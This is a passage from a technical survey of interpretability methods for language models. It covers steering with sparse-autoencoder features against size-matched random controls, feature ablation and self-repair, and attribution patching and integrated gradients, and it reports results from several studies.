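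The other problem is that subtracting 500 does far more than remove the feature. The philosophy feature's average activation was only about 12 higher on typical reflective answers than on practical ones. If its decoder direction has a length of about one, as is usual for this kind of SAE, removing the feature would take a push of a similar size on reflective text and a much smaller one on a recipe. The result of a −500 push therefore shows the effect of moving the stream a long way in the opposite direction, not whether recipes need the feature.

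### The same comparison on Gemma and Llama

On Gemma-2-2B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added three features with a total length of 345 and found that 21 of 36 practical answers (58.3%) were degenerate. Adding random vectors of the same length caused degeneration in 2 of 120 (1.7%). When they subtracted the vectors instead, the rates were 2.8% for the features and 5.0% for the random vectors. At this size, the features therefore caused more degeneration on Gemma than random vectors did only when they were added.

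The study has no single-feature result on Gemma at a perturbation length of 345. Steering with one feature did no detectable harm at length 200 but made 38.9% of practical answers degenerate at 400, so the combined-feature result doesn't show that combining features has any effect beyond that of length.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct provides a cleaner test, because its SAE comes from the same instruction-tuned model. The Qwen and Gemma SAEs come from base models, before instruction tuning. All the pushes below have a length of about 17.9, roughly half the average length of Llama's residual stream at that layer. The figures are for the practical prompts, with 24 outputs for each feature condition and 120 for each random one:

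| Push | Degenerate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Three features subtracted | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature subtracted | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random direction subtracted | 0.0% | 0.90 |
| Three features added | 0.0% | 0.42 |
| One feature added | 0.0% | 0.79 |
| Random direction added | 2.5% | 0.94 |

Steering with the features reduced lexical diversity more than steering with random directions, whether they were added or subtracted. The random directions did almost no damage by this measure, which doesn't rely on a pattern the researchers had seen in advance. Subtracting one feature did about as much damage as subtracting three, which suggests that the earlier gap between them at equal coefficients came from the greater length of the three-feature perturbation. Adding three features did more damage than adding one.

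### From a direction effect to an importance effect

Unequal damage from perturbations of the same size shows that size alone doesn't determine damage, but it doesn't establish that feature importance explains the difference. The study didn't measure how much a soup recipe depends on any of the steered features. They were selected for high activation on reflective answers and low activation on practical ones, so if importance is measured by how much the loss rises when a feature is removed, they should matter little to recipes.

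The unrelated sets come from features that are active on practical answers, and all five had higher degeneration rates than the reflective set, so damage may be linked to the features a task uses. But the rates within those five sets range from 8.3% to 54.2%, so activity on the task cannot be the main reason they differ. A fair test would also match features on natural activation.

The Gemma results better suggest that damage depends on the combination of direction and task, as the importance explanation predicts. Adding the three features with a total length of 345 made 58.3% of practical answers degenerate but only 22.2% of reflective ones. Subtracting them with a total length of 690 made 44.4% of practical answers and 97.2% of reflective ones degenerate. If directions differed only in how harmful they are in general, and prompts only in how fragile they are, the same kind of prompt should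 produce more degenerate answers in both cases, but the order reversed. This evidence is tentative and needs follow-up because it comes from three prompts of each kind on one model.

### Equal direction, different length

So far the controls have held length fixed and varied direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, also did the reverse. They steered seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or low toxicity, using differences between average activations and not SAE features. Their method turns each activation until its cosine with the concept direction reaches a target γ, then multiplies its length by a chosen factor β:

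y = β‖x‖(γs + √(1 − γ²)·v)

Here x is the original activation, s is the concept direction, and v is the direction of the component of x perpendicular to s. β does not affect the direction of the steered activation.

To measure damage, they used perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so a ratio of 1 means no harm. At γ = 0.7, lengthening the steered activation reduced the damage, even though it made the perturbation larger:

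| Length factor β | Perturbation size, as a fraction of ‖x‖ | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 262.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 151.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.80 | 107.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 83.5 |

The perturbation sizes assume that x starts perpendicular to s. The change in the intended behaviour varied by only 2.5 percentage points across the four lengths. Adding a multiple of s until the cosine reaches the same target gives a still longer perturbation, but at high γ this usually raised perplexity less than rotation at fixed length did.

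Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation of fixed length has limited capacity, so a strong concept component displaces other information. The formula partly supports this. At γ = 0.7 and β = 1, everything in the activation apart from the concept shrinks to 71% of its original size. With β = 1.2 it shrinks only to 86%, and with plain addition it doesn't shrink at all. In the GPT-2 experiments, losing part of the original activation also made some directions seem more sensitive than they were.

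Lengthening the perturbation helps mostly when the model is already badly broken. Making it 20% longer lowered the perplexity ratio from 1.71 to 1.69 at γ = 0.3, and from 8.0 to 6.2 at γ = 0.5. Length is a secondary influence at practical strengths, but these results show that a longer perturbation does not always do more harm.

### Equal length, different direction

In an appendix, Aparin and Gaintseva took an already steered activation and rotated the part perpendicular to the concept direction by 0.2 radians (about 11°) towards another direction. This didn't change the activation's length or its cosine with the concept direction. They tried random directions, concept directions from other datasets, and principal components (the high-variance directions).

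Averaged over both signs, the turn raised perplexity by 18% for random directions, 22% for other concepts and 38% for principal components. At half the angle, the increases were about 5%, 6% and 8%. The averages cover two cases for random directions, four for other concepts and two for principal components, so the ordering is tentative. But it agrees with the GPT-2 result that pushes in directions drawn uniformly at random have less effect than pushes that follow the natural variation of the activations.

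A random direction drawn uniformly is therefore a weak control. A feature could do more damage simply because it lies closer to the high-variance directions, regardless of its meaning or whether the task relies on it.

### Random directions that change behaviour

Random pushes can also alter what a model does. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, steered four models towards 11 behaviours, such as step-by-step reasoning, translation and writing code in C++. They added a direction after every layer, and either used one fixed coefficient or learned to compute the coefficient from the current activation:

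α = c·[h, 1]

Only the vector c was trained, on ten example answers per task. With a fixed coefficient, random directions rarely produced the behaviour. Their average success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 25%, compared with 74% for directions from a trained classifier. Learned coefficients raised these rates to 63% and 84%. Random directions were competitive on six of the 11 tasks.

A random direction is almost perpendicular to any useful one, but a controller can still use its small effects by setting the steering strength and sign separately at each token and layer. So researchers should not assume that a random vector has no effect, especially when they tune its strength.

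Hsu and colleagues also measured how steering towards one task changed accuracy on the others. Random directions did more collateral damage than classifier directions when the target was step-by-step maths, but the result varied between models when the target was refusing toxic requests or complying with harmful ones. They fitted the coefficients separately for each direction, so the perturbations probably differed in size. A random direction may need a larger perturbation to produce the same behaviour, which could explain the extra damage from steering towards maths.

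Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched perturbation sizes in a study of story writing, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They trained a classifier to predict from OLMo-3.1-32B's activations whether the next event in a story would change a relationship between characters. They then steered the model along the classifier's direction as it wrote 100 stories per condition, using one random direction of equal length as a control. At the two highest of six strengths, even steering along the random direction lowered the share of these "social" events.

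At the highest strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 26.1 points and steering away lowered it by 32.7. These changes would roughly cancel if the push had only its intended effect, but they average −3.3 points, and −3.6 at the next strength down. This is also consistent with a small general loss of social events under any large push, perhaps because some stories become incoherent (a story with no events counts as zero). The limits of 0% and 100% on the share could also distort the two changes differently. Jung and colleagues used only one random direction with one sign, so its effect could be peculiar to that vector. Reversing it would help distinguish a general loss, which would persist, from a chance effect, which would tend to change sign.

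### How to match perturbations

Steering several features at once requires matching the length of their sum. For three directions of length one, this is:

‖d₁ + d₂ + d₃‖ = √(3 + 2(cos₁₂ + cos₁₃ + cos₂₃))

The three reflective features on Qwen have pairwise cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110, so their sum is 1.91 times as long as a single feature. Ignoring this difference in length can create a large false effect. Adding all three at a coefficient of 500 put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9% of practical answers, while adding the philosophy feature alone at 500 put it into none. At 1,000, which roughly matches the length of the sum, the single feature put it into 55.6%, so more than half of the original gap came from perturbation size.

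Controls also need to account for differences in vector length between token positions. Based on the residual stream's average length on Qwen's prompts, a perpendicular push of 1,000 should lengthen it by a factor of 1.18, but the measured average was 1.57. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen attribute the difference to shorter vectors at the positions the model writes, but the measured average covers only the prompt. A more likely cause is that a few very long vectors raise the average length.

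Aparin and Gaintseva found such vectors at the first token of the prompt in Llama and Qwen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation of vector length was 479% of the mean over all prompt tokens but only 7% over final prompt tokens. If the vectors at most prompt tokens in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiment have a length of about 830, a perpendicular push of 1,000 would give the measured ratio of 1.57 and cosine of 0.64. It would turn the vector at a typical prompt token by about 50°, not the 32° that the average length implies. For a perpendicular push, the cosine is the reciprocal of the ratio, so the two are not independent checks.

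Matching the average perturbation size is not enough when tokens differ this much. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two methods that both preserve activation length and reach the same average cosine with the concept. One adds a fixed vector and rescales the result, and the other turns every token's activation by a fixed angle. At high strengths, turning by a fixed angle raised perplexity much more, possibly because adding a fixed vector barely turns the first token's unusually long activation, while the fixed-angle method turns it as much as any other. A good control should match the whole distribution of relative perturbation sizes across tokens, or use the same operation on every token in both conditions.

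The number of random directions limits what a comparison can establish, however many outputs each one produces. On Qwen, the joint push gave placeholder text in 9.7% of outputs, and the worst of the 50 random directions gave it in 2 of 48 (4.2%). If the joint direction were no different from a random one, it would rank worst of 51 about 2% of the time. The Gemma and Llama controls used only five random directions each, so a feature vector no different from a random direction would rank worst of six one time in six.

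Confidence intervals also have to account for outputs that share a prompt. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat the 72 outputs as independent when they give an interval of 4.8% to 18.7% for the joint placeholder rate. But six of the seven placeholder outputs came from the recipe and tyre prompts. Resampling the six prompts with their outputs, using the paper's counts, widens the interval to roughly 1% to 21%. This is still above the rate for random directions, though six prompts are too few for a reliable interval.

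Comparing conditions on one prompt avoids part of the problem. On the recipe prompt alone, 4 of 12 joint outputs contained placeholder text, compared with 2 of 400 random ones. This is strong evidence about this recipe but little evidence about other tasks.

Experiments should include other controls besides uniformly random directions. Adding differences between natural activations would test whether a feature does more damage than a perturbation along directions in which the model's activations normally vary. Adding other SAE features with the same total length, like the five unrelated sets, would test whether the chosen features are more damaging than other features.

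### Agreement and disagreement with perturbation curves

In preliminary perturbation-curve experiments, SAE features mostly needed as large an angle as random differences between activations before the model responded strongly. The steering controls seem to contradict this, because on Llama one feature cut lexical diversity to 0.27, while random directions left it at 0.90. A difference in models can't be the main reason, since both lines of work include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B.

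Much of the conflict disappears when the experiments use the same control. The curves show features against differences between natural activations, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a weaker control, directions drawn uniformly at random. The same features could therefore look ordinary against the first control and harmful against the second, as in GPT-2.

The perturbations also differ in size. The error-correction curves show where the plateau ends, while the steering experiments rotate typical tokens by about 50° at every position, probably far past that point for many of them. Two directions could leave the plateau at the same angle and still produce different outputs beyond it, one a readable recipe and the other invented codes. At rotations this large, the slight advantage that mixtures of features have in the error-correction curves would hardly matter.

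The curves would not show this difference, because they measure how far the output moves, not whether it still makes sense. On the cruder measures of text quality, the Qwen results show little conflict anyway. The philosophy feature and the random directions both reduced diversity to 0.65, and the random directions had a higher rate of degeneration.

Finally, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose features strongly linked to one style of answer, while the preliminary curves used either features that were active on the text or features picked at random. Features selected for such a strong link may have unusually large effects. Degeneration rates for the five unrelated sets ranged from about the random average to more than six times that, so the choice of features matters a lot. An experiment could resolve the disagreement by testing one group of features on one model against both kinds of random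 control, raising the angle gradually from the plateau to the strengths used in steering, and recording the model's internal response and the quality of its text throughout.

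## Removing features to measure their importance to a task

The size-matched experiments did not measure how much a recipe relies on any of the steered features. Ablation measures this directly.

### The procedure

For an SAE feature at one layer, ablation works like this:

1. Run the model on an example from the task and record the activation h at each token.
2. Encode h with the SAE, and compute the reconstruction error e.
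3. Set the chosen feature's activation to zero, or to its mean over some reference text.
4. Decode the edited list, add e back, and put the result in place of h.
5. Run the remaining layers and record the loss on the correct answer.

The feature's loss on removal is this loss minus the loss without ablation, averaged over the task's examples.

As with clamping, leaving out e in step 4 would attribute the SAE's reconstruction error to the feature. The SAEs that Guo and colleagues used on four models left between 4.5% and 27.5% of the variance in the activations unexplained. With a few dozen features active on each token, an error of that size can easily exceed one feature's contribution. Every feature would then look important, even those that never fire on the task.

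Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem differently in part of *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They run the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction twice, with and without the feature, and compare the two runs. Both runs leave out the SAE's reconstruction error, so the difference between them comes from the feature alone. However, leaving out the error slightly damages the model, and the feature might matter more or less than usual in the damaged model.

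Some of what a task needs may be in the SAE's reconstruction error, and removing features would never reveal it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) therefore treats SAE errors as separate units alongside the features.

Step 5 records the loss because accuracy is often too coarse for single features. In Guo and colleagues' example about the language spoken in Turkey, removing either of two features, or either of two sets of ten, changed the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to between 0.334 and 0.457. The top-ranked answer never changed, so accuracy would have stayed the same. The change in loss also shows whether a removal helped or hurt, and some removals here made the right answer more likely.

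### Zero or mean replacement

Setting a feature to zero changes only the tokens where it is active, while setting it to its mean also changes the tokens where it is inactive. Suppose a feature has an activation of 20 on one token in twenty and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Replacing the activation with the mean lowers it by 19 where the feature is active and raises it by 1 everywhere else.

Setting a feature to zero and replacing it with its mean differ most when the feature is always on. If a feature stays close to 10 on every token, setting it to zero removes a constant that the later layers have always received. This measures how much the model depends on the feature's presence, and it could do a lot of damage even though the feature carries almost no information about the text. Replacing the feature with its mean would do almost nothing, because that only measures how much the model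 depends on the feature's variation.

The choice of reference text also matters. Guo and colleagues average over other prompts from the same task, *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses a separate mean for each token position, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages over a dataset. An average over the task's own prompts can hide the features that define the task. If a feature fires at about 10 on every translation prompt and nowhere else, replacing it with its average over translation prompts changes almost nothing, however much translation depends on it. Its average over general text would be near zero, so replacing it with that average would reveal the dependence.

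Researchers also have to choose at which tokens to remove the feature. Guo and colleagues removed features at every token except the first, while Hoang and colleagues removed them only at the last token of the prompt. Removing features only at the last token can miss many that affect the answer. In Guo and colleagues' data, the feature never fired at the last token in 213 of the 548 feature-task pairs with a non-negligible estimated effect on the answer.

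### The size of a removal

Ablating a feature to zero removes a vector at each token. The vector's length is the feature's natural activation times the length of its decoder direction. The experimenter doesn't choose this length, so ablation also confounds perturbation size with feature importance.

For example, suppose feature A fires at 20 on fifty tokens of a task, feature B fires at 2 on five tokens, and both decoder directions have length one. Across all the tokens together, removing A makes a perturbation of length about 141, and removing B makes one of about 4.5. If any large change does harm, A would look much more important than B even if the task used neither.

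The loss from ablating a feature, uncorrected for size, is the better measure of how much a task relies on that feature, because firing strongly is part of how the model uses it. Correcting for size is necessary when the ablation is meant to test whether importance explains damage better than size does.

One remedy is to compare the feature with control features that fire about as often and as strongly. The other is to divide the loss by the length of the vector removed. In the Turkish example, one single-feature edit had a length of 97.0 and changed the answer's log-probability by 0.015 standard deviations. The other had a length of 24.2 and changed it by 0.201 standard deviations, which is 13 times the effect in total and about 54 times the effect per unit of length.

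Guo and colleagues applied the same correction to sets of up to ten features. They chose some sets by attribution and others by how strongly a feature's direction predicted the answer in a regression. Removing the attribution sets changed the log-probability by 0.31 to 2.17 standard deviations, depending on the model, and removing the regression sets changed it by less than 0.03. Part of that gap came from edit size. The regression sets had the shortest edits, probably because their features rarely fired on new prompts. Per unit of edit length, the attribution sets still had the larger effect on all four models.

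Dividing the loss by the length assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the length. If a feature is already near its best value for the task, the loss grows with the square of the length. Two features that fire at 2 and 20, with the same curvature κ, would then have losses of 2κ and 200κ, or κ and 10κ per unit of length, so the stronger feature would still look ten times as important after the correction. Reporting the loss and the length separately is safer because readers can check for either relationship. For a feature that never fires on the task, the loss per unit of length is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

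### Targeted ablation on four tasks

Hoang and colleagues used activity-matched controls in experiments on Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs at the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. The SAEs differ in how they limit the number of active features. A ReLU SAE keeps every feature with a positive activation, and a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE sets the limit over a batch of tokens and learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

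Four tasks required the model to use information from the prompt:

- **Copying:** a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model must give the word that followed it the first time.
- **Word Content:** each label goes with a set of trigger words, and the model must find the triggers among distractors and give the label.
- **PrOntoQA:** the prompt gives rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin", and the model must complete one.
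- **Translation:** the prompt shows a few translated words, and the model must translate another.

The researchers kept only examples that Gemma answered correctly, so accuracy with no features removed is 100%. For each task and SAE, they selected the features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of examples and were consistently active across different prompts. This gave sets of 4 to 78 features. They removed all the features in a set at once at that token and added the reconstruction error back.

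For comparison, they removed 20 control sets of the same size, made of other features with similar firing rates and average strength. The table gives accuracy after removing the selected features, with the average for the controls in brackets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word Content | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
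| PrOntoQA | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations. Accuracy was at least four standard deviations below the controls' average each time, so the larger drop was not just chance variation among sets of similar features.

The controls can't match the selected features exactly, because Hoang and colleagues selected every feature that met their 90% rule. The controls had to come from features that fire on fewer examples or less consistently. Even when each feature's activity matches, the length of the whole edit can differ, because it depends on how much the directions overlap. A moderate mismatch is unlikely to explain a fall to 18% when the controls stay at 94%, but it could explain more of the small difference on copying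 with the ReLU SAE.

The results also depend heavily on the SAE, so the choice of SAE partly determines how important a feature is. With the same model, layer and task (Word Content), accuracy was 76.5% after removing 25 ReLU features but 18.4% after removing 9 TopK features. The ReLU SAE may spread the relevant information over more features, many of which fail the 90% rule.

Hoang and colleagues note that these results don't show that each selected feature is necessary. This limits how well the results can explain steering damage, because testing whether feature importance causes the damage requires a measure of importance for each steered feature.

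### Features shared between tasks

To measure overlap, the same study divided the number of features that two tasks share by the number of distinct features across their two sets. The highest value for the TopK SAE was 0.40, between copying and Word Content. Given the set sizes, this means four of the five copying features were also among the nine Word Content features. With the Matryoshka SAE, Word Content had overlaps of 0.36 with translation and 0.31 with PrOntoQA. The highest overlap for the ReLU SAE was 0.13.

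None of these features appeared in a much larger set linked to a fifth task, recalling which country a city is in. For the ReLU SAE, that set had 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary, so 78 features picked at random would almost certainly have included some of them. The lack of overlap may be partly because the researchers selected the larger set with a different method, looking for features that could change the model's answer about a city's country when swapped between prompts.

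These overlaps support one premise of the importance explanation, that different tasks use different features. But the overlaps come from comparing lists of active features, not losses. Hoang and colleagues did not test the model on one task with another task's features removed, so their results don't show whether the TopK copying features matter as much to Word Content as to copying.

### One feature, many effects

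Most of the study is about how the effect of removing a feature varies between contexts. Removal always moves the residual stream along the same line, but the later layers can turn that movement into different logit changes. Hoang and colleagues removed each feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and compared the directions of the resulting logit changes. They counted an effect as consistent (a "directed ray") if the average pairwise cosine similarity of these changes was at least 0.80.

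Only 3 of the 239 features selected for the four prompt-based tasks met this standard, as did 25 of the 10,632 city–country features with enough data. Failing the standard makes sense for a feature involved in copying, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to raise different logits. City–country features more often had effects confined to a few directions (14% to 36% of them, depending on the SAE).

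A measure of importance should therefore average the losses, not the changes in the logits. The logit changes could cancel out across contexts and make a feature look unimportant even if removing it increases the loss on every example.

### Redundancy and self-repair

Removing one feature can understate its importance when another feature has the same effect. Suppose the model can recognise a subtraction problem using either of two features. Removing one might raise the loss by 0.02, and removing both by 1.5. Ablating features one at a time would rank both near the bottom in importance.

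SAEs make this situation likely because they can split one concept among several features. Guo and colleagues also estimated how well activity along other feature directions predicts activity along a selected one. Based on their medians for the four models, the other directions predict about 99% of its variance. So the information a feature carries is usually available elsewhere in the activation, although the later layers may not use it from there.

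Other components can also change what they do after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. The main evidence predates 2025 and concerns attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between token positions. When *The Hydra Effect* (2023) removed single attention layers while a model recalled facts, another attention layer increased its effect on the answer and made up for some of the loss. Ranking components by the total effect of removing them can therefore misrepresent how the intact model works.

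Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for individual attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. It occurred in several model families and sizes, on ordinary training text as well as narrow tasks. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. On some prompts it more than made up for the missing head, so ablation could make a helpful head look harmful.

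One cause they identified is the normalisation step before the output. Suppose a head supplies 1 point of the right answer's 11-point lead in the logits, and its contribution is at right angles to the rest of the final residual stream and 30% as long as the whole stream. Removing the head makes the stream about 5% shorter, so normalisation scales up what remains by about 5%. The lead then falls to about 10.5 instead of 10, which is about half the expected drop. The other cause is that some neurons normally cancel part of a head's output, and they cancel less when the head is removed.

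*The Hydra Effect* left open whether features show the same behaviour. This seems likely, because every layer after the SAE can respond to the missing feature, but the attention results don't show how large the effect would be.

Removing features together helps with redundancy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measures what a set of components leaves behind with a score called completeness:

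completeness = (score without the set − score without anything) / (intact score − score without anything)

"Without anything" means with the whole model ablated. A value of 0 means that removing the set does as much harm as removing everything, and a value near 1 means that the rest of the model can do the task without it. Most of Gemma's copying ability survives without Hoang and colleagues' TopK features. If Gemma's accuracy would be close to zero with everything removed, these features have a completeness of about 0.65 for copying and 0.18 for Word Content.

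The same approach would suit the three reflective features from the steering experiments. Removing their natural activations, first one at a time and then together, would be a more direct test of the claim that they are jointly necessary than subtracting 500 from each was.

### A table of losses by task and feature

An ablation study can measure how removing each feature affects each of several tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) did something similar with sets of components, using six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they used attribution to find the components that mattered in at least half of 1,000 examples. They then set each task's components to zero and measured accuracy on all six tasks.

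Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from removing its own set, minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' sets. Across five models, the gap was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points for attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, depending on the attribution method, and 29.4 or 26.8 points for single neurons. For SAE features, which they also tested on Gemma-2-2B, the gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, about the same as for neurons.

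This is better evidence than overlap that tasks depend on different features. Perturbation size still affects it, because another task's features may be mostly inactive on the task being tested, so removing them changes little. Li and Subramani matched their random controls to the removed sets on the number and type of components, but not on activity.

Averaging over a task can also hide features that matter in only a few examples. In their results, only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example also mattered in at least half of the task's examples, and SAE features were only slightly more consistent. If removing a feature raises the loss by 1 on 5% of examples and does nothing on the rest, the average increase is 0.05, the same as for a feature whose removal raises the loss by 0.05 on every example, so the spread across examples belongs in the table next to the average.

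Such a table would measure importance independently of the steering results. Researchers could ablate each feature on each task first, then steer all the features with pushes of equal size. If importance explains the damage, the ablation losses on arithmetic should predict steering damage on arithmetic better than the ablation losses on law do. If some directions are more harmful than others whatever the task, both sets of losses should predict that damage about equally well. O'Brien and colleagues' two refusal features in Llama would be good candidates for this test, since one did more harm to grade-school maths and the other to MMLU.

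Each entry measures how much the task depends on the feature's normal use, because ablation removes only activation that the model itself produced. It reflects how often the feature fires on the task, how strongly it fires, and how much the later layers rely on it when it does. It may not predict the loss from amplifying the feature.

A feature that never activates during a task gets an entry of zero, which may often be the case for refusal features on maths problems. A table of mostly zeros can't be used to rank the features, so the experiment needs features that activate on at least some of the tasks.

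## Attributing each task's loss to features

Measuring ablation losses takes a separate run of the model for each feature on each prompt. Attribution estimates the losses for all features from one forward pass and one backward pass per prompt. These passes also give the slope of the loss with respect to each feature's activation, even for features that never fire on the task, for which the ablation loss is always zero.

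### From ablation to attribution

Removing a feature with natural activation z and decoder direction d changes h by −zd. The first-order term of the Taylor expansion estimates the resulting change in loss:

L(h − zd) − L(h) ≈ −z(g·d)

The attribution is z(g·d), or natural activation times slope. If it is negative, the feature is lowering the task's loss, and removing it should raise the loss by the same amount. On a text with many tokens, the products add up:

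attribution = Σ zₜ(gₜ·d)

The sum is over token positions t, and gₜ is the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the residual stream at position t. This gradient includes effects on later tokens, which take in information from position t through attention.

Neel Nanda described this shortcut in 2023 under the name attribution patching. It is a substitute for activation patching that takes less compute. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and measure how the output changes. *Sparse Feature Circuits* applied attribution patching to SAE features.

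Attribution is often concentrated in a few features. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used an SAE with 12,288 features on a version of GPT-2 Small. The task was to identify which of two people named in a sentence receives something. At the relevant tokens, 1,612 features were active. Of these, 48 accounted for half of the total absolute attribution and 343 for 90%. The other 10,676 features, 87% of the dictionary, were inactive at those tokens and so were not candidates for attribution. A researcher could still steer any of them, but attribution would not help predict which ones would do harm.

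### Attribution and slope

Additive steering puts the same vector αd on every token, so the first-order estimate of its effect is:

L(h + αd) − L(h) ≈ α·Σ (gₜ·d)

This sum is the slope of the task's loss for the feature. Unlike attribution, it doesn't depend on natural activation. Two invented features show how much this matters:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 0 | 30 |
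| Slope | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Attribution | 0 | −0.3 |
| Predicted change in loss on removal | 0 | +0.3 |
| Predicted change in loss when steered by 50 | +1.0 | −0.5 |

B ranks first by attribution and A ranks last. A researcher who wanted to steer without harming the task might therefore choose A, which plays no part in the task, but steering A would raise the loss by 1.0. Steering B, which the task relies on, should lower the loss.

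Attribution and slope can also lead to different conclusions about an active feature. Suppose a feature fires at 30 on one token, where its slope is −0.01, and is inactive on nine others, where its slope is 0.002. Removing it should raise the loss by 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. Steering by 50 on all ten tokens should also raise the loss, by 50 × (−0.01 + 9 × 0.002) = 0.4. So steering can harm a task that depends on the feature even without curvature, because it adds the feature on tokens where the task doesn't use it.

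The right predictor depends on the steering method:

| Method | First-order prediction for the change in loss |
|---|---|
| Add α | α × slope |
| Clamp to c | c × slope − attribution |
| Multiply by k | (k − 1) × attribution |

Attribution is the right quantity for multiplying but not for adding, because multiplying changes the activation only where the feature already fires. Clamping requires both attribution and a quantity suited to adding.

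### Integrated gradients

Plain attribution uses the slope at one point, so it can be wrong when the loss is curved. Suppose a feature's natural activation is 10, which is the best value for the task, and the loss rises by 0.005 times the squared distance from that value. Removing the feature raises the loss by 0.5, but the slope at 10 is zero, so plain attribution predicts no increase.

Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the average slope along the path from the feature's absence to its natural activation:

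attribution = z × (average slope between activations of 0 and z)

In the example, the slope runs from −0.1 at zero to 0 at 10 and averages −0.05. The attribution is −0.5, which exactly predicts the increase in loss from removing the feature. In practice, researchers approximate the average by measuring the slope at a few points.

Averaging the slope corrects the estimate for ablation but can make the prediction for steering worse. Steering by 50 moves the activation from 10 to 60, which raises the loss by 12.5. The plain slope predicts no change. The average slope of −0.05 predicts a 2.5 drop in loss, because it is averaged over activations below 10, while steering moves the activation above 10.

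Averaging the slope along the steering path would give the correct damage, but it would require running the model on steered activations at every step. A single run at the end of the path gives the damage directly. Integrated gradients also gives feature A an attribution of zero, because the feature's natural activation is zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how accurate these estimates are for attention heads and other components, using activation patching as the truth. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The second-order method adds the curvature term from the Taylor expansion:

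| Model and task | Plain attribution | Second-order | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, finding the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, finding the recipient | 14.8% | 5.7% | 3.2% |
| Pythia-410M, finding the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.6% |

Integrated gradients removed most of the error in the first two cases but little of it in the last. On Pythia-410M, the curvature term more than doubled the error because the perturbation was too large for a second-order expansion.

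The curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found it to be 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. So a researcher can't tell which slopes to trust by looking at the component alone.

Attribution can overstate effects as well as understate them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that attribution explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of connections between components, and overstated those effects by about a factor of two. For one badly misjudged connection, the response levelled off as the activation moved towards its value on the contrasting prompt, so the initial slope was too steep to estimate the full effect accurately.

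*AtP* (2024) describes two ways attribution can miss a real effect. Large positive and negative effects can cancel in the gradient, and attention can be saturated. When a head already puts nearly all of its weight on one token, a small push barely changes the weights, so the slope is close to zero even if a larger push would redirect the head. Saturation matters especially for steering, which uses large pushes.

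### How far a slope predicts a finite change

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared a local slope with the effect of a finite change in Qwen3-32B. They used 601 pairs of logic questions, each with an original and a reworded version. At layer 54 of 64, they replaced the original's activation at the last prompt token with the reworded version's. They measured the effect on the margin, the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the strongest wrong one.

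The replacement changed the margin by an average of 0.90 in absolute value. The slope's prediction was off by 0.18, about a fifth of the typical effect, and averaging the slope along the path reduced the error to 0.13. In exact arithmetic, averaging over enough steps would eliminate the error. Doubling the number of steps changed the result by only 0.002, so the remaining error may come from running the model in low-precision arithmetic.

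This result is encouraging for slopes, but the conditions were favourable. The perturbation was a difference between two natural activations, at one token, with only ten layers left to distort it. Additive steering pushes every token at once, so its effect includes interactions between positions that a sum of separate slopes omits. The push can also be much longer than a natural difference, and Guo and colleagues found slopes unreliable for long pushes.

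The slope did much worse halfway through the network, where Hu and colleagues used it to predict which rewordings would turn a correct answer into a wrong one. It scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the original question's margin scored 0.87 without any information about the rewording. Steering usually targets the middle layers, so the slope may also be a poor predictor of steering damage.

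The halfway test is an imperfect comparison of layers, though, because it used one token's activation to predict the effect of rewording the whole prompt. Even at layer 54, the measured effect of replacing that activation differed from the effect of rewording the prompt by 0.39 on average, more than twice the slope's own error.

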